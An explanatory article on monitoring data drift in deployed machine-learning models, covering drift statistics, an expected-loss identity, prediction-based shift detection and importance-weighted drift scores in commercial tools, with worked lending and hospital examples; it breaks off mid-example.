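# Drift monitoring weighted by what a model relies on

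## When does a change in the data matter to a deployed model?

Drift monitoring means comparing the data that a machine-learning model receives in use with earlier data, usually the data on which its developers trained or tested it. A change between the two can be an early sign that the model has become less accurate, or it can make no difference to accuracy, and the size of the change alone does not show which. Model-aware drift measures are meant to distinguish these cases by scoring each change according to how much it affects what the model uses, such as the features that weigh most in its predictions.

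Drift measures are useful mainly because the people who run a model often can't check its accuracy every day. Checking requires labels, the true outcomes that the model tries to predict, and these often come late.

### Why labels arrive late

Banks use scorecards, models that turn facts about a customer into a probability of default, to help decide on loans. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. If the scorecard is accurate, about five of them will default. The business can't count the defaults until the 12 months are over, and by then it may have scored another year's applicants with the same model. For some consumer loans, the wait is as long as 36 months, according to *Label-Free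 Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts, every 24 hours, whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks. A mistaken prediction of survival can take up to two weeks to come to light, which can be too long because the model keeps issuing daily predictions. Meanwhile, hospitals change their practices. One of the seven changed how often it ran two blood tests, and the researchers' monitor detected both changes without labels. Two others switched to a more sensitive version of a third test, but the monitor detected no shift there.

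A simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates how late labels delay detection. Its detector raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm comes soon after performance begins to drop. With labels a week late, it lags by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With the delays typical of mental-health outcomes, months to years, it never comes within the simulated period. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period.

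### Comparing reference data with production data

During the blind period, a monitor has little more than the model's inputs and predictions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The monitor starts with a labelled batch of reference data, which is either held-out test data or data from an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably. It then divides the production data, the stream the deployed model receives, into windows of a day or a week and compares each window with the reference batch. Drift is any difference between their distributions.

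Most monitors compare data one feature at a time, using a number that summarises how far two distributions differ. Three such measures are common.

The population stability index (PSI) is the standard choice in banking. It sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of data in each bin. With pₖ for the reference share of bin k and qₖ for its production share,

PSI = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) · ln(qₖ / pₖ).

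Identical distributions have a PSI of zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues report a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2. These cut-offs have little theoretical basis. Chance alone can produce a higher PSI when the sample is smaller or there are more bins, so a fixed cut-off is stricter in some settings than in others. The PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in one data set but not in the other.

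The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of data at or below each value. In large samples, the associated statistical test can flag changes too small to matter in practice. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men in a customer base of 100,000 moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would care about a change of half a percentage point.

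The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the data points of one must move to turn it into the other. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves and is measured in the feature's own units, such as years, euros or degrees.

None of these numbers involves the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues say their metrics aim to detect a change and do not examine its effect on the predicted default rates. Engineers use feature drift as a stand-in for lost performance, although Leest and colleagues note that the two correlate only weakly. Evidence from live use is also limited. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, of which nine evaluate it in live production.

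### The expected-loss identity

For one important class of drift, we can say exactly, in a few lines, what a monitor would have to know to tell harmful drift from harmless drift.

The loss measures how bad a prediction was once the label is known. The simplest version is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The model's expected loss at input x, written r(x), is the average loss over the labels that such inputs get. With the simple loss, r(x) is the probability that the model is wrong at x. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) call r(x) the conditional risk in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

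Let p(x) be the density of the reference inputs and q(x) the density of the production inputs. The model's expected loss on reference data is ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, the average of r over the reference inputs.

Covariate shift is drift in the inputs while the probability of the label given all the inputs stays the same. An applicant with a given income, debt and job history is then as likely to default as before, but the mix of applicants is different. The model is the same and so is the link between inputs and labels, so r(x) is the same too, and the expected loss in production is ∫ q(x) r(x) dx. Subtracting one from the other gives

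change in expected loss = ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) · r(x) dx.

Both densities add up to one, so when one region gains data, others lose it. If the model erred equally often everywhere, these gains and losses would cancel, and no covariate shift could raise its overall error rate. A shift raises the error rate only when it moves data towards inputs on which the model errs more often, and a shift the other way lowers the rate below what was measured in testing.

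Suppose that a lender's model is wrong for 4% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and that 70% of the applicants in the reference data are salaried.

| Production data | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% salaried (no drift) | 0 | 0 | 8.8% |
| 50% salaried | 0.17 | 0.20 | 12.0% |
| 90% salaried | 0.27 | 0.20 | 5.6% |

Each shift moves a fifth of the applicants from one group to the other. One raises the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, and the other lowers it by the same amount. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the same for both. PSI is more misleading, because under the banking rule of thumb the harmful shift counts as a small change and the helpful one as substantial.

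The same can happen with real data. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables that takes labelled examples as context instead of training on them, under 14 shifts. One used US census records from 1994, with men as the reference data and women as the production data. Accuracy at predicting who had a high income rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, probably because fewer of the women had one, so the guess "low income" was right more often. In another shift, on forest types, the reference data were plots at 2,000 to 2,500 metres and the production data were plots above 3,000 metres, and accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. Two standard drift tests detected drift every time in both cases. One measures the distance between whole samples (maximum mean discrepancy), and the other measures the distance from new points to their nearest neighbours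 in the reference data. Both tests also detected drift every time on three more of the seven shifts that Nguyen and colleagues class as benign, meaning that accuracy dropped by less than 4.8 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of the identity for the simple right-or-wrong loss, in which accuracy changes only when data enter or leave the set of cases the model gets wrong. They also show that the change in accuracy can never exceed the total absolute difference between the two distributions, though on real data it is seldom close to that limit. A very small drift is therefore safe, but a large one may or may not be harmful.

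In the forest example, the reference data contain no plots above 3,000 metres, so even a full set of reference labels would give a monitor no direct evidence of how often the model errs above that elevation.

### When the link between inputs and labels changes

If the probability of the label given the inputs also changes, the identity needs a second term, the average change in r(x) over production inputs. Cai and colleagues estimate a more careful version of this split by comparing r only at inputs that are common in both data sets, but they need some production labels. Without labels, this part of the loss cannot be detected if the inputs are distributed as before. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into a set of about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected the drift in every window when the distribution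 of the features changed, but missed it when only the link between features and fraud changed.

The assumption can also fail when a data pipeline breaks. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If a failed table join records zero activity for people who are listening every day, the data look as if many subscribers have lost interest. But these subscribers are less likely to leave than those with zero recorded activity were before the failure. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found, by applying the identity and reweighting the labelled reference data with the ratio q(x)/p(x). When customers' behaviour had really changed, the average error of the estimate was 0.01, against 0.12 for assuming no change. When the join had failed, reweighting did worse than assuming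 no change, with an average error of 0.16 against 0.09.

### What a model relies on

The identity gives r(x) as the ideal weight for a change. But r(x) depends on both the model and the label, and the label is missing in the blind period. Model-aware drift measures instead weight a change by how strongly the model's output depends on the part of the input that has moved, which can be computed without the label.

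Feature importance is a single number per feature for how much the model's predictions, or its accuracy, depend on that feature. A common way to measure it is to shuffle the feature's values across the data and record how much accuracy falls. Feature attribution instead gives a feature's contribution to one particular prediction. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It is the average change in the expected prediction when the feature's value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the input's features. The SHAP values for an input sum to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

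For a linear model the arithmetic collapses to something very simple. Take a risk score with two features:

score = 5 + 0.1 × (debt ratio in %) − 0.5 × (years in current job).

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP value of each feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. This formula holds for both main kinds of SHAP value if the features are independent. If the average applicant has a debt ratio of 40%, six years in the job and a score of 6, an applicant with a debt ratio of 70% and two years in the job scores 11. The debt ratio contributes 0.1 × (70 − 40) = 3 of the 5 points above average, and the short job history contributes −0.5 × (2 − 6) = 2. A feature with a coefficient of zero would have a SHAP value of zero however far it was from the mean.

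A feature's importance score is the average of its absolute SHAP values over many applicants. If debt ratios typically lie 10 percentage points from their mean and job histories four years from theirs, debt ratio has an importance of 1 and job history has an importance of 2. The score depends on how much a feature varies as well as on its coefficient.

Now suppose the average debt ratio among applicants rises from 40% to 50%. The average score rises by one point, as does the average attribution of the debt ratio if the old mean stays as the baseline. If true risk rises with debt exactly as the formula predicts, the higher scores are correct and the expected error is unchanged. If true risk has always risen twice as fast, a model that was about right for the average applicant now underestimates the risk of many applicants. The predictions, importances and attributions are identical in both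 cases, so they can't show whether the model has got worse; only the labels differ. A change in a feature the model ignores can also make its predictions worse if the outcome depends on that feature.

Model-aware measures fall into four families, according to which part of the model's behaviour they use. Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs, and a monitor can measure it with the same distances it uses for features. Relevance-weighted drift multiplies or filters each feature's drift score by that feature's importance. Attribution drift is a change in the feature attributions between reference and production data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) calls this explanation shift and tests for it with SHAP values. Subspace methods measure drift only along the directions in input space,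 each a combination of features, that change the model's output.

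## What can a change in a model's predictions reveal?

A deployed model normally gives the same prediction every time it receives the same input. If the distribution of its predictions changes by more than chance allows, the distribution of its inputs must therefore have changed. But the inputs can also change without affecting the distribution of predictions, because many different inputs can produce the same prediction.

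Prediction drift is easy to monitor because it needs no labels, and a model with hundreds of features may have only one output. Naveed and colleagues found that it is one of the four properties monitored most often, along with feature drift, safety, and operational matters such as response times. They add that prediction drift alone does not show that a model performs worse.

### Measuring prediction drift

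A lender's model might give each applicant a probability of default. The monitor applies the PSI to these scores as it would to a feature, using the same bins for the reference applicants and each new batch. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, banks often choose bins that hold similar numbers of customers and may also use these bins to set credit limits.

Suppose this lender uses three risk groups of unequal size:

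| Risk group | Reference share | Production share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | (0.5 − 0.6) · ln(0.5/0.6) = 0.0182 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | (0.2 − 0.1) · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.0693 |

The PSI is about 0.088, below the customary cut-off of 0.1, so a monitor using that cut-off reports no substantial change even though the high-risk group has doubled.

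*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the banking cut-offs to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. Unlike these cut-offs, a statistical test takes sample size into account. When nothing has shifted, the number of production cases times the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With three bins and 50 applicants, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.088 or more about 11% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, it would almost never do so. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 customers in ten equal bins with no shift, 24% of the samples reached a PSI of 0.25, the rule of thumb's threshold for rebuilding the model.

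A better test would rule out sampling chance as the explanation for the extra high-risk applicants, but the lender still would not know whether the model's scores for them are right.

### Black-box shift detection

A classifier with many classes usually gives a probability for each class, and these softmax outputs add up to one. Black-box shift detection compares the model's outputs on reference data with its outputs on production data. It is called "black-box" because it needs no access to the inside of the model.

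The method comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays. The model predicts pneumonia for 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Since the model hasn't changed, the difference must come from the X-rays.

Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, in which the share of each label changes but the inputs with that label look the same as before. For example, an outbreak brings more pneumonia without changing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. They also assume that the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. This usually holds if the model predicts each class more often for its true members than for other inputs. Under these assumptions, they prove that the shares of the predicted classes change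 if and only if the shares of the true classes do. In a trial on the handwritten digits of MNIST, they removed some of the fives. Their test detected the change better than a test on the images, and nearly as well as one that used the true labels.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether the method also works when label shift does not hold. They trained classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and zooming images, removing examples of one class, and making small adversarial changes designed to cause errors. They varied the strength of the alterations and the share of images affected, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

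For the softmax outputs, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities and declared a shift if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/10. They divided by ten because each of the ten tests could raise a false alarm. They ran similar tests on other representations of the images. The table shows the share of shifts detected with different numbers of production images.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
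|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted classes only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Accuracy of a second classifier trained to tell new images from old | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs did best overall. Predicted classes did much worse because they discard most of the score. For example, an image whose probability of being a cat falls from 95% to 55% is still classified as a cat. Even the softmax test needed large samples to detect weak shifts, and with 10,000 images it detected the slightest noise only 10% of the time.

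Detection rates don't measure harm, and some of the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues detected were harmless. In one case, the reference data showed 100 objects from one range of angles and the production data showed them from the opposite range. The tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift between the original MNIST training and test sets, which researchers had generally treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which made no important difference to accuracy either.

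The softmax outputs alone could not separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, so Rabanser and colleagues used labels. They checked the original model's predictions on the images that the second classifier most confidently identified as new. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample.

Medical monitors use the same idea. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, distinguishes monitors that compare the whole softmax vector, in one case for 14 diseases, from monitors that track a single number, such as the largest probability. Monitors that track a single number can miss large changes. For example, if a model goes from giving most patients a 90% probability of pneumonia to giving them a 90% probability of healthy lungs, its largest probability stays the same.

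### A test on hospital records

Subasri and colleagues used black-box shift detection for their Toronto mortality model, which has 91 input features. They tried several detectors on artificial shifts and chose one that compares the model's outputs using maximum mean discrepancy. Then they applied that detector to differences a hospital might see in practice.

The detector found shifts for patients under 65, which were stronger the younger the patients were, and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions. It found none between the sexes. It found a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic hospitals, but not the other way around. It found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with a 14-day rolling window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

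Subasri and colleagues then used the labels to check the model's performance. Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. After the changes in the two blood tests, the AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. In the move from community to academic hospitals, it fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger ones. But another measure, which gives more weight to how well the model identifies the few patients who die, fell by 0.26 for the younger group. So the same alarm can accompany worse performance for one group and mixed results for another.

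They also report that retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm gave an AUROC 0.44 higher during the pandemic than leaving the model unchanged. This figure is hard to accept at face value. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the five diagnostic groups whose results they give in the text.

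### When the predictions are enough

The predictions contain everything a monitor needs if the model's score, s = f(x), carries all the information that the input x holds about the label. Any two inputs with the same score then have the same probability of each label. Because the loss depends only on the score and the label, they also have the same expected loss, so r(x) is a function of the score alone, h(s).

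Under covariate shift, the expected-loss identity becomes

change in expected loss = ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) · h(f(x)) dx = ∫ (q̃(s) − p̃(s)) · h(s) ds,

where p̃ and q̃ are the densities of the scores in the reference and production data. The inputs have dropped out. However much the features have moved, the loss is unchanged if the distribution of scores is unchanged. If the scores have moved, the monitor can calculate the effect, because it can estimate h from the labelled reference data.

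Return to the lender. Suppose that 2% of low-risk applicants default, 10% of medium-risk ones and 30% of high-risk ones. Each applicant is more likely to repay than to default, so a model that picks the likelier outcome predicts repayment for everyone, and its error rate in each group is the default rate. The overall error rate goes from

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.2%

to

0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 10.0%.

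The shift that the PSI rule didn't flag raises the error rate by more than a third. If the high-risk group had shrunk instead, the error rate would have fallen. Weighting each bin by its expected loss shows the direction and size of the effect, which the PSI can't show.

Confidence-based performance estimation goes further by estimating the loss from the scores themselves. If a score of 10% means a 10% chance of default, a model that predicts repayment at that score is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging these error rates over the production scores estimates the current error rate. *FMMO* (2026), which describes a framework for model monitoring, points out that this estimate depends on the model's own confidence and can't identify the features or groups behind a decline.

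### What breaks the condition

Scores can be right on average and still fail the condition. Suppose a model gives a score of 10% to two equally large groups of applicants, one with a default rate of 5% and the other with a default rate of 15%. The score is correct for the two groups together. If only the riskier group applies next year, which is an ordinary covariate shift, the error rate rises from 10% to 15%. Every score is still 10%, so there is no prediction drift.

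The general case splits in two. Let h₀(s) be the average loss at score s in the reference data and h₁(s) the average loss at the same score in production. Then

change in expected loss = ∫ (q̃(s) − p̃(s)) · h₀(s) ds + ∫ q̃(s) · (h₁(s) − h₀(s)) ds.

A monitor with reference labels can calculate the part that comes from a change in the distribution of scores. The remainder comes from a change in how scores relate to labels, which can't be learned from the predictions. This remainder is zero if the sufficiency condition holds and the drift is a covariate shift.

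The remainder can be large when a model ignores a relevant feature or gives it the wrong weight, as when a hospital model uses only one of two features that affect a patient's risk. It can also be large when the data contain groups that nobody has recorded. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Developers may test it on images from many clinics, but hospitals with poorer cameras may later become its main users. If the program makes more mistakes on poor images but gives them similar scores, its scores will change little overall.

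Coarse outputs cause the same problem. A detailed score may contain all the relevant information, but three risk groups or a yes-or-no prediction may not, because applicants can become riskier without changing category.

Finally, the link between inputs and labels may change. Naveed and colleagues found only two sources out of 94 that monitor this.

### One change, two explanations

In the special case of label shift, the link between inputs and labels changes, but the predictions can still be enough to estimate the model's average loss. The distribution of inputs within each true class stays the same, so the average loss within each class does too. A monitor then needs only the new class shares, which Lipton and colleagues recover from the predictions and the confusion matrix.

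Their pneumonia example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose the model flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without it. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, it flags about 0.1% and is wrong for 0.08% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Under label shift, the new share of patients with pneumonia, π, must satisfy

0.6π + 0.0004(1 − π) = 0.05,

which gives π ≈ 8.3% and an error rate of about 3.3%.

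Suppose instead that January brought a covariate shift, and that the flag carries all the information the X-ray holds about pneumonia. About 60% of flagged patients had pneumonia in August, so the same share does in January. Then only 3.0% of patients have pneumonia, and the error rate is about 2.0%. The predictions are identical in both cases, so they don't reveal which explanation is right.

Information about the inputs can help identify what caused a change in predictions. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images, and from a mixture of both. It combines the model's outputs with features from a self-supervised encoder, a network that learns to represent images without labels, which helps with subtle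 changes in the images. The method worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

### Shifts that cancel out

Changes in several features can offset one another in the predictions. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes of a lender's customers that shift at once, one lowering predicted default rates and the other raising them. An analyst who looks only at the average prediction may wrongly conclude that the population is stable. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is more reliable, since a mix of much safer and much riskier customers can have the same average as before but a wider spread. However, offsetting changes can also leave the whole distribution the same.

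*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. In the reference data, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. The label is their sum plus random noise, and the model predicts x₁ + x₂. In production, the two features swap ranges.

Each feature has left its old range entirely, so its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, the maximum, and a monitor that checks each feature separately would raise two alarms. If the features are independent, though, the predictions have the same triangular distribution before and after the swap, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. (Mougan and colleagues mistakenly give it as uniform between 0 and 3.) A monitor of predictions would raise no alarm, but their explanation shift detector, which compares SHAP values, can detect the swap.

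Raising no alarm is correct here. The label still equals x₁ + x₂ plus the same noise, so the model's errors are as large as before. The condition for sufficiency also holds, because the label depends on the features only through their sum, which is the score.

The result depends on the model adding the features correctly even outside the ranges in its training data, which a model built from decision trees would not do. Such a model would treat any x₁ above 1 like the largest values in training and any x₂ below 1 like the smallest, so nearly all its predictions would be close to 2 while the true values still ranged from about 1 to 3. Accuracy would fall, and the narrower spread of predictions would reveal the problem.

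With a small change to the example, monitoring the distribution of predictions misses a real problem. Suppose the label is 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 plus noise, and the model still predicts x₁ + x₂, giving x₁ half the weight it should have. In the reference data x₁ averages 0.5, so the model's errors average zero. After the swap x₁ averages 1.5, and the predictions are too low by 1 on average, but their distribution is the same as before.

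## How is drift in each feature weighted by its importance?

A monitor that checks each feature separately can detect changes that cancel out in the predictions, such as the swap in the last example. But in a model with hundreds of features, it will also raise alarms about features that hardly affect the predictions. Relevance-weighted drift is meant to reduce these alarms. If Dⱼ is the drift score of feature j and wⱼ is its importance, scaled so that the importances add up to one, the total is a weighted mean:

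weighted drift = Σⱼ wⱼ · Dⱼ.

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) uses this formula with a classifier's own feature importances, and several commercial tools use a version of it.

Suppose a lender records four features of each applicant. It has just launched a phone app, so many more people now apply by phone than at a branch.

| Feature | PSI | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
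| Debt ratio | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |
| Years in current job | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Income | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.0600 |
| Application channel | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

The plain mean of the four PSIs is 0.34, and the weighted mean is 0.085. The weighted mean leaves out the largest drift, which is in the channel feature. This is reasonable if the channel carries no information about default beyond what the other three features carry. But if phone applicants are riskier than branch customers with the same debt, job history and income, the drift should count, because the model gives both groups the same scores.

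The weighted mean also dilutes the drift in income, which the model does use. Income's PSI of 0.40 is a substantial change under the banking rule of thumb, but the weighted mean is below 0.1, which the same rule treats as no substantial change. Income's PSI would have to rise above 0.50 before the weighted mean reached 0.1. The banking cut-offs are for the PSI of a single distribution, so anyone who monitors a weighted mean needs different ones.

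### How monitoring tools combine drift and importance

When prediction drift rises, users of Fiddler's monitoring software can open a table that lists each feature's drift, its impact, and the product of the two, which Fiddler calls "Prediction Drift Impact". Fiddler describes this product as a heuristic. The higher it is, the more likely the feature is to have contributed to the prediction drift. In the lender's table, income would come first and the application channel last.

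Until the user supplies the impact values, Fiddler's table has a dash in both the impact and product columns, so the user sees only unweighted drift. Fiddler's *Global Explainability* defines feature impact as the average absolute change in the prediction when the software randomly removes the feature. Fiddler reserves "feature importance" for the average change in loss. The two can differ a lot, since a feature that the model has picked up from noise can change many predictions without improving them.

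The documentation for DataRobot, a machine-learning platform, describes a chart in *Data drift* that plots each feature's drift against its importance without multiplying them. The vertical axis shows drift, measured by PSI, and the horizontal axis shows importance, scaled so that the most important feature is at 1. A drift threshold, 0.15 by default, and an importance threshold divide the chart into quadrants. Features with high drift and high importance are red, and DataRobot advises investigating them immediately. Those with high drift but lower importance are yellow, and DataRobot advises monitoring them closely. Features with little drift are green.

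On this chart, the lender's application channel would be yellow, so the largest drift would still be visible. Income, with an importance of 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, would be red or yellow depending on the lender's importance threshold. According to DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, a deployment's status is by default "Failing" if at least one important feature exceeds the drift threshold and "At Risk" if only less important ones do. Users can also star a feature to make it count as important whatever its score, or exclude one they expect to drift.

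But a feature appears on the chart only if DataRobot tracks it. By default, DataRobot selects 25 features automatically and computes no drift for the rest. Users can choose the features by hand instead, and for most models they can include features the model does not use. If a chosen feature has no impact score, DataRobot shows "N/A" as its importance. Switching back to automatic selection can remove such a feature if it isn't important enough.

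For its own models and custom ones, DataRobot uses permutation importance, which is calculated by shuffling a feature's values. For models that run outside the platform, it uses an ACE (alternating conditional expectations) score, which measures how closely a feature on its own is related to the target in the training data. This score doesn't depend on the deployed model, so drift in a feature with a high ACE score would turn the deployment red even if the model ignored that feature.

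Other tools use importance as a filter. In Azure Machine Learning, users can restrict drift monitoring to the N most important features. A sample configuration in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* sets N to 10 and applies one threshold to all the numerical features. The top ten features then count equally, and the rest are ignored. If the lender set N to 3, the monitor would never compare the old and new application channels. Microsoft lists lower costs as a reason to monitor only the most important features. The filter requires training data as the reference and the name of the target column. The standard setup compares recent production data with earlier production data, so it doesn't rank features by importance.

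IBM likewise defines its feature drift score as the change in the distributions of important features. According to IBM's *Configuring drift v2 evaluations*, users can select these features themselves or upload a list. If they have set up SHAP explanations, the software picks the features automatically.

### Averages that give more weight to large drifts

Deepchecks, a software library for testing models and data, used to take the plain weighted mean by default. Deepchecks reasoned that drift in a more important feature would have a greater effect on the model's performance. In Deepchecks' *Aggregation Methods*, the default is now the "L3" score, which cubes each drift score before weighting it and then takes the cube root of the total:

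L3 = (Σⱼ wⱼ · Dⱼ³)^(1/3).

The L5 version uses fifth powers. Cubing makes large drift scores dominate the total, so a strong drift can affect it even with a small weight. The next table applies these formulas to the lender's PSIs. The last column shows the results if the application channel's importance is 0.01 instead of zero and income's is lowered to 0.14 to keep the sum at one.

| Method | Channel has importance 0 | Channel has importance 0.01 |
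|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| L3 | 0.213 | 0.251 |
| L5 | 0.274 | 0.368 |
| Maximum, without weights | 0.880 | 0.880 |

With an importance of 0.01, the channel adds little to the weighted mean but raises L5 by about a third. If its importance is zero, it adds nothing to any of the three weighted scores, and its drift would register only if every feature had a minimum weight or a separate check covered it. Deepchecks reports that L3 correlated best with actual performance loss "across various use cases", but gives no figures.

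A worked example in Deepchecks' *Feature Drift* shows that a weighted drift score can have little to do with accuracy. Two of the example's four features have artificial drift. The numerical one has a drift score of 0.699 and an importance of 0.31, and the categorical one has a drift score of 0.229 and an importance of zero. The weighted mean is 0.254, nearly all of it from the numerical feature. Deepchecks suggests that such a score can be a good indicator of possible deterioration when labels are unavailable. But the labels in this example are random zeros and ones in both the training data and the new data, so any model would be right about half the time on fresh data, with or without the drift. The model had fitted noise, and the importances reflect which features it used to do so. Deepchecks wrote the example to demonstrate the software, not to test the method, but a real model that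 has overfitted would have the same problem.

### When the product equals the effect on predictions

For a linear model, we can work out exactly when drift times importance is the right quantity. Let the prediction be

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ,

and let Δⱼ be the change in the mean of feature j between the reference and production data. The mean prediction then changes by Σⱼ bⱼΔⱼ, and feature j accounts for bⱼΔⱼ of this.

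Let σⱼ be the standard deviation of feature j in the reference data. Take the feature's importance to be |bⱼ|σⱼ, the size of its coefficient times its standard deviation. Take its drift to be |Δⱼ|/σⱼ, the shift in its mean measured in standard deviations. Then

importance × drift = |bⱼ|σⱼ × |Δⱼ|/σⱼ = |bⱼΔⱼ|.

The standard deviation cancels, and the product is exactly the size of the feature's effect on the mean prediction. In the risk score from the first section, the debt ratio had a coefficient of 0.1 and its mean rose from 40% to 50%. If its standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points, its importance is 1.25 and its drift is 0.8. Their product is 1, equal to the one-point rise in the average score.

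The tools described above use other drift scores, and with those the result no longer follows. If a feature has a normal distribution whose mean shifts while its spread stays the same, its PSI with very fine bins is the square of the standardised shift, (Δⱼ/σⱼ)². Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the PSI, although it only doubles the effect on the predictions. Multiplying importance by the PSI can put features in the wrong order:

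| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, \|b\|σ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Effect on the mean prediction | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| PSI | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| Importance × PSI | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Feature A has the larger effect, but feature B has the larger product.

The order comes out right if a feature's importance is instead the rise in the model's mean squared error after shuffling that feature's values. For a linear model whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the feature, this rise is 2bⱼ²σⱼ². Multiplying it by the PSI gives 2(bⱼΔⱼ)², twice the square of the feature's effect. The products are now 0.32 for feature A and 0.18 for feature B, so A ranks first. Whether the ranking is right can therefore depend on whether the importance measure suits the drift measure, and a user who uploads importances from elsewhere may end up with a mismatched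 pair.

Drift scores with a maximum value cause another error. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Deepchecks uses for the numerical features in its example, can't exceed 1. Suppose the lender's model also adds 2 points to the risk score for each percentage point of the central bank's interest rate. The rate's standard deviation during the reference period was only 0.05 percentage points, so its importance was 0.1. Now the rate rises by 3 percentage points, which adds 6 points to every applicant's score. The rate's Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, and multiplying that by its importance gives 0.1. The rise in debt ratios, which added one point, has a distance of about 0.31 if debt ratios are normally distributed, and a product of 0.39. The monitor would rank the debt ratio first even though the interest rate moved the scores six times as much. Importance measured on reference data is low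 for any feature that barely varied in that data, even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it.

### Opposite shifts

The product is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a feature pushed the predictions up or down. Take two features with coefficients of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the first rises by 0.5, and the mean of the second falls by 1. The products are

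2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1,

which add up to 2. The change in the mean prediction is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

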